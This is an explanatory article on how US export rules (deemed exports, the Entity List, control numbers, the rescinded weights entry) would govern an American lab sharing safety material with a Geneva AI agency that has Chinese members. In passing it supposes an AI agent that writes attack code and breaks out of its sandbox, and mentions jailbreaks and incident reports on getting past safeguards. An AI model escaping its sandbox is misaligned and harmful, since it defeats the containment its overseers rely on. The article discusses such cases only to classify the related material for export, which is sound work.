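# US export controls and joint AI safety work with China: what American labs and officials may share in an international agency

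## What US export rules cover and what an AI agency would share

United States export controls are federal rules on what may leave the country, who may receive it and what the recipient may do with it. They cover goods such as weapons parts and machine tools, but also information, including design files, source code and an engineer's spoken explanation of how a chip works. They therefore affect any plan to study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) with China. Researchers and governments have proposed international agencies that would inspect AI laboratories or test their models, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Many of the most capable models belong to American companies, so an agency with Chinese members would have to ask those companies for access, data and computing power. US export law would determine much of what they could provide.

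### The statute and the office that applies it

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern US exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. "Dual-use" usually describes things with both civilian and military applications, but the statutory definition also includes applications in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many sales of commercial AI fall within this definition.

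The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the President to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside a foreign country. These controls apply to all items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner transfers them, so they cover a Swiss body that passes on American software. The Act also covers some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as work relating to nuclear explosive devices and missiles. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the government should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for purposes such as restricting exports that would significantly help other countries' militaries.

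The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for firms that trade with China, one branch of BIS drafts the rules, advises exporters and processes licence applications, while another monitors compliance. BIS officials also visit foreign recipients to check that they are who they claim to be and are using the goods as promised. If a recipient prevents a visit, BIS may scrutinise later applications more closely or add the recipient to one of its restricted lists. An international agency that received American chips could also expect a visit.

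The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sorts the controls into four kinds in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. List-based controls apply to particular items, such as advanced AI chips. End-user controls apply to particular recipients, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei. End-use controls depend on the purpose, so otherwise unrestricted equipment needs a licence if a Chinese factory will use it to make advanced chips. Services controls cover what Americans do, even when no controlled item changes hands, so an American engineer would need permission to help that factory. One joint project can fall under several of these controls at once, so a lab that checks only the item may miss others that apply.

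*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that other statutes control exports alongside the 2018 Act. The State Department controls weapons and military services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Department of Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls reactor equipment. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions that restrict dealings with certain countries, companies and individuals. Anything controlled exclusively under one of these regimes falls outside the EAR, but the regimes can overlap. A lab that tests whether its model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon may have to deal with both the Energy Department and BIS.

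### Why a conversation can be an export

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as, among other things, a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a controlled file from the United States to Geneva is therefore legally an export, just as shipping a controlled item there would be.

The definition then goes further and drops the border altogether. If someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is a deemed export. A release can happen in speech or writing, or when a foreign person inspects something and the inspection reveals the technology or the code. So an American engineer who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese visitor over lunch in San Francisco has exported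 it to China, and so has a colleague who leaves the drawings open on a screen while the visitor reads them. The same release outside the United States, to a national of a third country, is a deemed reexport: a Swiss laboratory that lawfully holds the drawings makes one when it shows them to a Chinese employee. (The EAR excuse some releases of this second kind, on conditions about the employer and the employee.)

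How far these rules reach depends on some narrow definitions. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. That includes a process recipe a factory could use to make an AI chip, but not a diplomat's view of whether China will soon make such chips. Information outside the definition is outside the EAR, with a minor exception for the anti-boycott rules. Sharing source code, the text that programmers write, can be a deemed export, but sharing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, cannot. The rules therefore treat a tester who reads a chatbot's replies on a screen differently from one who reads the source code of the program that produces them.

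The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals. It includes foreign governments, most foreign companies and international organisations, so an international AI agency would itself be a foreign person, even if it had its office in New York and employed mostly Americans.

BIS (2016) adopted these definitions of technology, release and export two years before OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. None of them explicitly addresses a model that stays on its owner's servers while customers query it over the internet, and this omission causes much of the legal doubt about AI testing.

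### The vocabulary of licences and lists

The phrase "subject to the EAR" causes much confusion about AI and export law. It means that the rules cover an item, not that anyone needs a licence. BIS defines it to include everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain American components or come from American technology. The definition excludes, among other things, published information and the results of fundamental research. Nearly every unpublished program in an American lab is therefore subject to the EAR, and most of the work is finding out whether another provision requires a licence for that particular program, destination and recipient.

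| Term | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to the EAR | Within reach of the rules, whether or not a given transfer needs a licence | An American lab's unpublished testing software, even on a server in Geneva |
| Item | A commodity, a piece of software or technology | A chip, the program that runs on it, or the know-how for making it |
| Control number (ECCN) | The code of an entry on the Commerce Control List, which fixes the destinations that need a licence | 3A090, for advanced AI chips: "3" stands for electronics and "A" for equipment |
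| EAR99 | The class of items subject to the EAR that no entry on the control list names; most need no licence unless the recipient or the use is restricted | A private program for scoring a chatbot's answers, if no entry covers it |
| Licence | Permission that BIS gives for a particular export or other regulated activity | Leave to ship a stated number of AI chips to a named buyer |
| Licence exception | A standing permission that replaces an individual licence when the exporter meets its conditions | Licence Exception ENC, which can cover an AI product with encryption in it |
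| Knowledge | Awareness that something is so or very probably so; wilful blindness counts | A lab ignores messages showing that its partner will forward controlled code to Beijing |
| Entity List | The BIS list of foreign organisations to which items subject to the EAR may go only under licence | Huawei |
| Listed institute | A Chinese company, university or research body on the Entity List | The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
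| SDN list | The Treasury's list of blocked persons, with whom almost all dealings are forbidden | A blocked businessman who tries to buy a chatbot subscription |
| Is-informed letter | A letter by which BIS tells one company that specified transfers now need a licence, without a published rule | Notice to a chipmaker that one of its AI chips now needs a licence for China |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | A chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation | An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000 |

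The Entity List and the SDN list are easy to confuse, but they affect research differently. The Entity List restricts what a listed institute may receive. It does not itself stop Americans from attending meetings with a listed institute's staff or reading its papers. The SDN list bars Americans from nearly all dealings with anyone on it.

### What an international AI agency would do

These agencies are still proposals, mostly modeled on existing bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets many countries share machines that few could afford alone. Civil aviation has international procedures for investigating accidents and sharing the lessons. An AI agency based on these examples would have four jobs, which would require quite different things from an American company.

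Inspection means checking that a laboratory does what it has declared, for example that a training run was as large as reported or that promised safeguards are in place. Inspectors would want the lab's own test results, incident reports, records of computing time and a description of its safety techniques. Under a stricter scheme, they would also want to examine the model weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

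Testing requires more from the lab. Evaluators need access to the model, computing time, and test methods. In the dangerous fields, these methods include question sets on pathogens with the correct answers, or practice networks for a model to break into. Some tests involve retraining the model to find out whether its refusals are easy to remove, which requires either the weights or a special form of access that the lab sets up. The agency would presumably want to share the test results with all its members.

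Pooled research would involve sharing safety techniques, such as ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests or of monitoring one that acts on its own. A paper may explain the idea, but the working version is source code, and trying it on a large model takes computing time and often weights. Incident reports can also be sensitive, although they seem the mildest of the four because they need only a document. A report that helps other labs will explain how the system got around its safeguards, and that explanation can also show people how to make it happen again.

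"Safety material" here means test results, test methods, incident reports, safety techniques, model access, model weights and computing time. The EAR have no such category. Two items from the same test, such as the score and the program that produced it, may fall under different provisions, and a lab has to clear each one separately.

### An agency in Geneva

Suppose that such an agency exists in Geneva and that both the United States and China belong to it. An American lab has offered it an unreleased model, so that the agency can find out how far the model would help someone to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The agency assigns a team of twelve. Three of the twelve are Chinese citizens:

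- an employee of the agency;
- a permanent resident of the United States, on secondment from an American lab;
- a researcher from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which BIS has placed on the Entity List.

For a second project, the agency wants 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to install in Geneva and use to test a Chinese company's model.

A scientific body would staff a team in much this way, and 1,000 chips is a small cluster by the standards of the companies whose models the team would test. But the three Chinese members differ in legal status despite sharing a citizenship, since one has American residency and another has an employer on a restricted list. The lab's lawyers would also want to know what the nine other members may share.

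### The five questions

The EAR's own decision tree, which BIS's *Interactive EAR* lists as a supplement to part 732, is for exporters of every kind of item. For joint work on AI safety, five questions are enough.

1. **Is the material controlled?** Some of what the lab would share is outside the EAR, because the lab has already published it or because it is not "technology". For the remainder the lab must find a control number or conclude that the item is EAR99. Model weights need particular care. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an entry for them, and BIS rescinded that rule in November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

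2. **Who receives it?** The address on the parcel is only the beginning. Controlled source code that goes to the agency is an export to Switzerland, and a deemed reexport to China may follow as soon as a Chinese member of the team opens the file.

3. **Does access count as an export?** The team may need only to type questions and read the replies, while the model stays on a server in the United States. No copy of the weights leaves the country. Whether anything else does is disputable, and the main case is the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

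4. **Is the recipient listed?** An unfavourable answer can undo a good result on the first question, because exports to a listed body generally need a licence whatever the item's classification, as the Commerce Department warns; even EAR99 items are caught unless the particular entry on the list is narrower. For the Geneva team, the difficulty is whether giving something to one researcher amounts to giving it to BAAI.

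5. **Does the work need shared computing?** BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR, a position that the law firm WilmerHale recalls in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 departs from it for advanced chips. According to the National Law Review, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The 1,000 chips in Geneva come to about 16 million. The agency is not a Chinese company, so a great deal hangs on the word "for".

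Taking the questions in this order saves work. Entity List restrictions apply to items subject to the EAR, and a test method that is already public is not, so the lab can let the BAAI researcher read it without going through the later questions. The lab would still need to check the services controls and the Treasury's sanctions separately.

If the answers show that a licence is required, the lab can apply to BIS for one, though a licence exception may make an application unnecessary. BIS's *Part 748* covers requests for a licence, an advisory opinion, or a classification, which supplies the item's control number. BIS does not allow exporters to treat a classification or an advisory opinion as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR.

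A licence suits a single, well-defined transfer. An agency that tested new models every few months would have to apply constantly, with different people and different material each time, so a licence exception written for its work, or an act of Congress, would suit it better. International status would not by itself exempt the agency, because the export rules' glossary counts international organisations as foreign persons, along with foreign governments.

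## Step 1: Is the safety material controlled at all?

The Geneva agency has asked an American lab for a set of tests in biology and hacking, and the team will write a report at the end. The lab has to sort this material before it considers who is on the team. Some of it will fall outside the EAR, some will be EAR99, and some may match an entry on the Commerce Control List that requires a licence for China. The lab checks the exclusions first because anything they cover needs no control number.

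### Published information

Unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it further. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, gives as examples subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and open websites. Nothing in the section obliges a lab to ask BIS before it publishes. A lab that posts its scoring program on a public website thereby takes the program out of the EAR, and so does a developer that releases its model weights for anyone to download. (Some encryption software stays inside even after publication, as do ready-to-use computer files for making guns.)

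The exclusion also covers some material that is still private. A researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to the co-authors, editors or reviewers of journals and similar publications, at home or abroad, if she intends the information to become public once the journal accepts it. She may send it on the same terms to people doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference. A Chinese co-author can therefore read a joint paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, months before the paper is published. The intention to publish has to be real, so if the lab always meant to publish only a summary of a dataset, the exclusion covers only the summary.

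Information does not qualify for the exclusion if its further distribution is restricted, and an international agency would restrict much of what it shares. A report on a portal for member governments is not public, even if sixty governments can read it. Neither is a briefing at a closed meeting, or a file whose recipients have signed a confidentiality agreement. This is awkward for dangerous material, because a lab that discovers a way around its own safeguards has less to check under the EAR if it publishes the method to the whole world than if it shares it in confidence with twelve evaluators.

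### Fundamental research and standards

Work that has not yet produced a paper may be outside the EAR too. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The EAR exclude technology and software from such research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. The definition does not mention universities, so a company's safety team can qualify and discuss its unpublished findings with Chinese colleagues while the project is under way.

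Once a lab decides to keep a result proprietary, this exclusion no longer applies and the result becomes subject to the EAR. For example, the polished code that a lab keeps for its own products is subject to the EAR, even if a paper on detecting deception in chatbots from the same project is not. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a lab lends a university proprietary code for a study, that code stays subject to the EAR no matter how open the study is.

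Review before publication would be a particular problem for the agency. Safety researchers sometimes withhold details that would help an attacker, and an agency that tests models on biology would want the power to require this. BIS accepts a review that only protects patent rights and delays the paper temporarily, and a sponsor's review that only checks for its own proprietary information. It also makes allowances for review by the US government, but not for review by an international committee that can remove a dangerous protocol. Researchers who accept such a veto are no longer free to publish without restriction, so the material they produce comes under the EAR until the restriction lapses. A committee whose advice the researchers could refuse would probably not have this effect.

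US government funding can add further conditions. Research under a grant that limits foreign participation qualifies only if the researchers comply with those limits and remain free to publish. A general reminder in the contract to obey export law does not disqualify the research.

A less familiar exclusion, for work on standards, may suit an agency better. It places unpublished technology or software released for a "standards-related activity" outside the EAR on two conditions. The material must be EAR99 or on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons (with additions for some cryptography and satellite items), and the standard must be public or meant to become so. BIS defines a standard as any document that sets rules or guidelines for products or processes, for common and repeated use, and the definition covers procedures for checking conformity.

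A published protocol for testing whether chatbots help people make weapons would seem to fit the provision. Engineers from an American lab could then bring unpublished EAR99 test methods to drafting sessions with Chinese delegates present. The provision also covers applying a standard, so the agency could argue that it covers testing a model against the finished protocol. It is hard to predict how far BIS would accept that argument for a confidential test of one company's unreleased model.

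### "Necessary" and "required"

Information that no exclusion covers may still be outside the EAR if it is not "technology", meaning information "necessary" for developing, producing, using or maintaining an item. Software counts as an item, so a lab's unpublished method for training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is technology.

Test results are harder to classify. In the EAR's glossary, BIS defines "development" as all stages before serial production, including design analysis and prototype testing, so a result is not exempt just because it came from a test. But a model's score of 62% on a biology exam is probably not technology, because it would not help anyone build or run the model. A table showing which change in training raised the score from 40% to 62% comes much closer to being technology, since a rival developer could use it.

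The glossary lists forms that technology can take, and "models" is one of them, between "diagrams" and "formulae". This proves little about AI. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, the word has been there since at least 1996. (BIS's order to Anthropic in June 2026 appears to treat a whole AI model as technology, which is new and contested.)

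A second word, "required", limits what the control list covers. Information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for one of the purposes above, and it falls under a control number only if it is also "required" for a listed item. The current EAR glossary uses both words, with this difference, although Mayer Brown writes that the EAR use "required" where the statute has "necessary". The "required" limit comes from a general note to the list, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page reproduces.

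"Required" technology is only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer can reach at most 399 MHz with techniques A, B and C, but can pass 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology. By the same reasoning, general knowledge about cooling a data centre does not become advanced-chip technology just because the data centre contains advanced chips.

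### Finding the control number

The control list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and divides each into five groups lettered A to E. Software is in group D and technology in group E, so an entry that begins "4E" covers technology for computers. Most safety material matches no entry and is classified as EAR99. Exceptions are most likely in hacking, biology and chemistry, and chip design.

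#### Hacking tools and reports of weaknesses

The EAR defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or alter data, or make the device run instructions from outside. Protective countermeasures are techniques for executing code safely. BIS gives the example of sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed area of the machine. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

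Entry 4D004 covers software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and part of entry 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software. The list does not control intrusion software itself. A jailbreak prompt is very unlikely to count as intrusion software, because it is text and because the refusal training it defeats is not a technique for executing code safely. The answer could differ for an AI agent that writes working attack code and breaks out of its sandbox. A report explaining how to rebuild that code could contain 4E001 technology, and a testing program that launched such attacks automatically could fall under 4D004.

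4E001 has two carve-outs for defenders. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with those responsible for resolving it or coordinating that work. If the agency's member states give it a charter to coordinate fixes, a lab can report a vulnerability to it under these carve-outs. If the agency only collects incidents for study, the lab has a much weaker case for using them. Information that falls within either carve-out is outside 4E001 but still subject to the EAR. Neither carve-out covers the attack software itself under 4D004.

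#### Pathogens, chemicals and weapons uses

The list covers dangerous pathogens and toxins in entry 1C351 and chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons in 1C350. Entry 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. A test question about which family a virus belongs to contains no such technology. But a question probably does contain it if the answer gives the steps for growing a listed virus, including an unpublished fix for the step where most attempts fail.

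It is less obvious which steps are "required" for a controlled virus, because no performance figure like the 400 MHz above separates it from an uncontrolled one. In BIS's example of military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use counts, "regardless of significance". On that reading, a minor step peculiar to a listed pathogen would be controlled, but a standard cell culture method that laboratories also use on harmless organisms would not.

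The weapons end-use rules in part 744 of the EAR apply regardless of an item's control number. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the recipient will use the item to develop, make or use chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles. Testing a chatbot for dangerous knowledge is not a weapons use, but a lab with good evidence that a team member's institute works on biological weapons could not rely on the agency's peaceful purpose to avoid the licence requirement.

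#### Chip technology

Technology for developing or producing the advanced chips in entry 3A090 falls under 3E001. Ordinary safety work does not need it. Nobody could work out how to design or manufacture a chip from the number of chip-hours in a training run. The risk arises with proposals to verify an agreement through hardware, such as chips that report their location or record how much computing they have done. Inspectors might want to examine the circuit that does the reporting, and its unpublished design could be 3E001 technology.

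### Limits outside the EAR

A good answer under the EAR does not settle the rules of other departments, and three sets of those rules could affect an evaluation.

**Nuclear information.** Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about the production of special nuclear material, is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher worked it out without seeing a classified file. The EAR's exclusion for publication doesn't apply to Restricted Data, because it covers only unclassified material. A lab that writes a nuclear test set with correct answers therefore needs the Energy Department's advice before anyone outside the government sees it. Restricted Data may go to a foreign country only under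 a formal agreement.

The State Department's arms regulations control **technical data**, which is information for designing, making, operating, repairing or modifying articles on the US Munitions List. A test of whether a model can improve a missile's guidance might include such data. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. Its rules also cover defence services, so an American who helps foreigners design a weapon can need permission even if everything he tells them is public. A lab that does not know which department controls an item can ask the State Department for a formal determination of jurisdiction.

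**Personal data.** Incident reports often come with logs of what users typed. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has restricted deals that give China and five other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. Data counts as bulk when it covers more than 100,000 people for combinations of ordinary identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial records, or 100 for human genomes. The rule applies even if the names are removed.

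The Justice Department's rule depends on residence and employer, while the deemed-export rule depends on citizenship or permanent residency. A BAAI researcher who lives in Beijing is a "covered person", but a Chinese employee of the agency who lives in Geneva is not automatically one. The rule concerns commercial dealings, such as data sales and contracts with suppliers, and has exemptions for official US business. An unpaid exchange of incident logs may therefore fall outside it, depending on the agreement under which the lab shares them. Limiting the logs to the few conversations that explain the incident avoids most of the problem.

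### The short life of the entry for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 listed model weights under control number 4E091. That entry covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that much. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), no existing model had reached the threshold, which was about double the computation used to train the most advanced ones.

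The entry excluded both open weights and closed models that needed no more training than it would take to match the best open models. It covered a closed model built from an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A companion provision also controlled weights from abroad if the developer had trained the model on controlled American chips.

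A lab needed a licence to send such weights anywhere, unless an exception for entities from the United States and 18 favoured partners applied. BIS would start from a presumption of denial for everyone else. Switzerland was not among the partners, so an agency headquartered in Geneva would have faced that presumption even if it had no Chinese members.

BIS never enforced the entry. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its officials were not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But the announcement was a press release, and the rule stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury observes that this left companies to judge the risk for themselves. In August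 2026, BIS's text of the EAR still contained the provision on foreign weights.

The rule of 19 November 2026 removed both 4E091 and that provision, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It is an interim final rule, already in force but open to comment until 19 January 2027.

### What closed weights are now

An American lab's closed weights no longer have their own entry, 4E091, but they are still subject to the EAR because they are unpublished and of US origin. This is true whether they count as software or technology. BIS put 4E091 in group E, which suggests that it thought of weights as technology. Without an entry, they are most likely EAR99. Surprisingly, a lab's most valuable file therefore appears to have the same classification as its unpublished scoring script.

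A lab would be unwise to act on that classification alone. BIS can require a licence by is-informed letter, as it did in June 2026 for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It can also impose temporary controls under the 0Y521 series of control numbers while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might use the series for AI models once it identifies the technical characteristics that concern it.

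A model's purpose could also bring its weights under an existing entry. The EAR's definition of "specially designed" excludes software developed for general purposes, provided that documents from the time of development show this. A general chatbot that is good at hacking should qualify for this exclusion. A version that a lab has retrained to produce attack code, perhaps to find out how dangerous the model could become, is closer to the software in 4D004, though nobody has settled whether that entry applies to weights at all.

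### Eight items classified

The table shows the test's results for typical safety material from an American lab when no letter from BIS applies. Each item is unpublished unless the first column indicates otherwise.

| Item | Likely class | Reason | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation report | Not subject to the EAR | Anyone can read it and pass it on | Very sure |
| Unpublished score | Outside the EAR; EAR99 if it counts as technology | A bare number does not help anyone to develop or run the model | Fairly sure; less so for detailed results |
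| Refusal-training method | EAR99 | It is technology for developing software that no entry names | Fairly sure |
| Unpublished safeguard weakness | EAR99 for a jailbreak; possibly 4E001 for a method of building attack code | The 4E001 carve-outs apply only if the recipient has a part in the repair | Fairly sure for jailbreaks, unsure for attack code |
| Biology test set containing protocols | 1E001 for steps peculiar to listed pathogens; the remainder EAR99 or already public | The protocols are production technology | Sure that the set needs splitting, unsure about particular questions |
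| Interpretability code, for examining a model's internal workings | EAR99 | It is analytical software that no entry names | Fairly sure |
| Incident report with logs | Mostly EAR99; possibly 4E001 in part | The logs may contain attack code, and the personal-data rule needs a separate check | Unsure until someone has read the logs |
| Closed weights | EAR99 since 19 November 2026 | BIS removed the only entry that named them | Moderately sure; BIS could change this quickly |

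EAR99 material, which appears in almost every row, remains subject to the EAR after it arrives in Geneva, though the label is easy to mistake for clearance. The agency would be reexporting the material if it forwarded it to Beijing. The weapons end-use rules and the Entity List still apply, as do the embargoes on countries such as Cuba and Iran, which might also be members of the agency. The lab should mark its EAR99 files so that the agency does not confuse them with public documents, and record why it classified them that way.

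### The Geneva test set and report

Suppose the lab's biology test has 500 questions. The answers to 380 of them are already public in textbooks and journals. Another 100 draw on unpublished experience of general laboratory work, such as why a cell culture dies. These are EAR99, and so is the lab's scoring key. The last 20 contain detailed protocols for pathogens on the control list, with corrections that the lab's experts have never published. The lab should assume these are 1E001 technology, which needs a licence for Switzerland as well as for China.

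The simplest solution is for the lab to send the agency 480 questions and withhold 20. American staff could put those 20 to the model in the United States and give the agency only the score, which probably doesn't count as technology under the export rules. The agency would then have to trust the lab for that part of the test. This is a real loss, because those questions best separate a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. If the agency wanted to see them, the lab would apply for a licence.

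The hacking test divides in a similar way. Practice networks with well-known flaws are public or EAR99. Unpublished attack methods and the program that launches them need to be checked against 4E001 and 4D004. The carve-out for vulnerability disclosure is little use here because the team is measuring the model's skill, not fixing flaws.

The report is easier if the team plans from the start to publish it. All twelve members, including the BAAI researcher, could then work as co-authors on a journal manuscript. A report for the agency's own website is less clearly covered, because the clause on co-authors refers to journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications. The team could instead rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, but only if it accepts no proprietary or security restrictions on the results. The exclusion would not apply if a lab demanded a general veto over the report.

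Any confidential annex needs its own classification. If the annex reproduces the model's answers, and one of them contains an unpublished protocol for a listed pathogen, 1E001 still covers the protocol even though a machine wrote it. The agency might argue that an annex written in Geneva is foreign technology with a little American content. The EAR release foreign technology going to China if controlled American technology makes up no more than 25% of its value and the agency has filed a one-time report with BIS. But the protocol's value would be difficult to determine, so the agency would do better to leave it out.

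## Step 2: Sharing with Chinese nationals under the deemed-export rule

Most of the Geneva agency's test material is EAR99 or already public, and a reader's nationality seldom matters for such material. A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one, and EAR99 technology can normally go to China without a licence. The American lab can therefore show a Chinese colleague its scoring key or its refusal-training method. Nationality matters for the rest, which includes the 20 pathogen protocols, unpublished methods for building attack code, and some chip know-how.

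BIS could enlarge that remainder quickly. If it put an AI technique in the temporary 0Y521 series, the technique would need a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, under eCFR's *Regional stability*. The lab would then need permission to explain it to a French tester as well as a Chinese one. The Defense and State Departments must first agree to each listing, which lapses after a year unless BIS extends it. BIS used the series for AI in January 2020, when it listed software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite imagery.

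### What counts as a release

A Chinese visitor who walks past racks of AI chips doesn't learn how to make them, so the lab has released no technology. The University of Pittsburgh advises that a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, although disclosing the technology or source code behind it may need one. For example, a Chinese biologist could run a controlled fermenter in an American laboratory, but the laboratory might need a licence to show her the unpublished drawings for it.

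When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that being able to open a file does not count as a release, so an evaluator with a login to a shared drive has not received every document on it. But anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will lead to an unlicensed release, needs the same permission as for the technology itself. A lab that gave a mixed team one large folder would need access logs to prove who had read what, so it is easier to keep the controlled files in a separate folder.

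The recipient's location matters too. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled design by video to a colleague in Beijing, that is an ordinary export to China, so exemptions for deemed exports don't apply, even if the same conversation would have been lawful in California.

In 2014 Intevac, a Californian maker of equipment for producing hard disks, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle BIS charges that it had released controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence. Some of the releases came after Intevac had realised it needed a licence, while its application was pending. A joint project likewise has to keep a Chinese national away from controlled technology that requires a licence until BIS has answered the application.

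### Which nationality counts

The rule depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat an Indian who becomes a British citizen as British, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. By the same reasoning, a researcher who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so showing her a controlled file does not require a licence for China.

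The State Department's arms regulations differ from the EAR. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. The lab could show the Shanghai-born Canadian a file about chips under the EAR, but showing her a file about missile guidance would count as an export to China, which a lab that checked only her current passport would miss.

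The exemption for US permanent residents covers anyone with a "green card", and the one for protected persons covers refugees and people with asylum. The rule applies to nearly everyone else. BIS includes students, tourists, scholars and diplomats, so a Chinese official at a meeting in Washington is covered as much as a Chinese engineer at a lab.

A work visa does not exempt a Chinese national from the deemed-export rule. Chinese graduates who join American labs on H-1B visas can wait years for permanent residency, because US law caps the number of green cards for each country of birth. Their employers must certify in the visa petition whether they need an export licence for the worker.

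Employers can also break the law by checking workers' status too much. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over its export checks. The department said GM combined these checks with its checks of permission to work, and so demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A lab staffing a joint project should ask about citizenship or immigration status only where the work involves controlled technology, and should not turn away green-card holders because they are Chinese.

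### Chip technology is mostly exempt

Advanced AI chips are among the easier subjects for a mixed team in the United States to discuss, even though Washington has worked hard to keep the chips from China. BIS requires a licence to send the technology for these chips to China, but the regulations, as published in the eCFR in June 2026, exempt deemed exports and deemed reexports. The exemption also covers technology for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and some know-how about chipmaking equipment. Without it, American chip companies would need licences to share this technology with many of their own Chinese engineers.

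The rule of 19 November 2026 probably leaves this exemption in place. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends the neighbouring paragraph, which sets the destinations that need a licence, and its summary of the changes does not mention deemed exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the result as a return to the earlier requirements by country group, with five countries added. Those requirements included the exemption before the AI Diffusion Rule. A lab should still read the amended paragraph before relying on the exemption, because BIS could remove it with a single line.

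If the exemption survives, it helps with proposals to verify an AI agreement through hardware. Suppose an American chipmaker has designed a circuit that reports a chip's location. A Chinese engineer working in California could study the unpublished design and look for ways to cheat it, and her nationality would not require the chipmaker to get a licence. She could not take the design home to Beijing or open it there on her laptop.

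BIS controls technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. In these transistors, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. The deemed-export exemption for this technology covers most foreigners but not people from a group of countries that includes China. If the location circuit were on such a chip, a Chinese engineer could discuss what the circuit reports, but her employer might need a licence to show her how the factory makes the chip.

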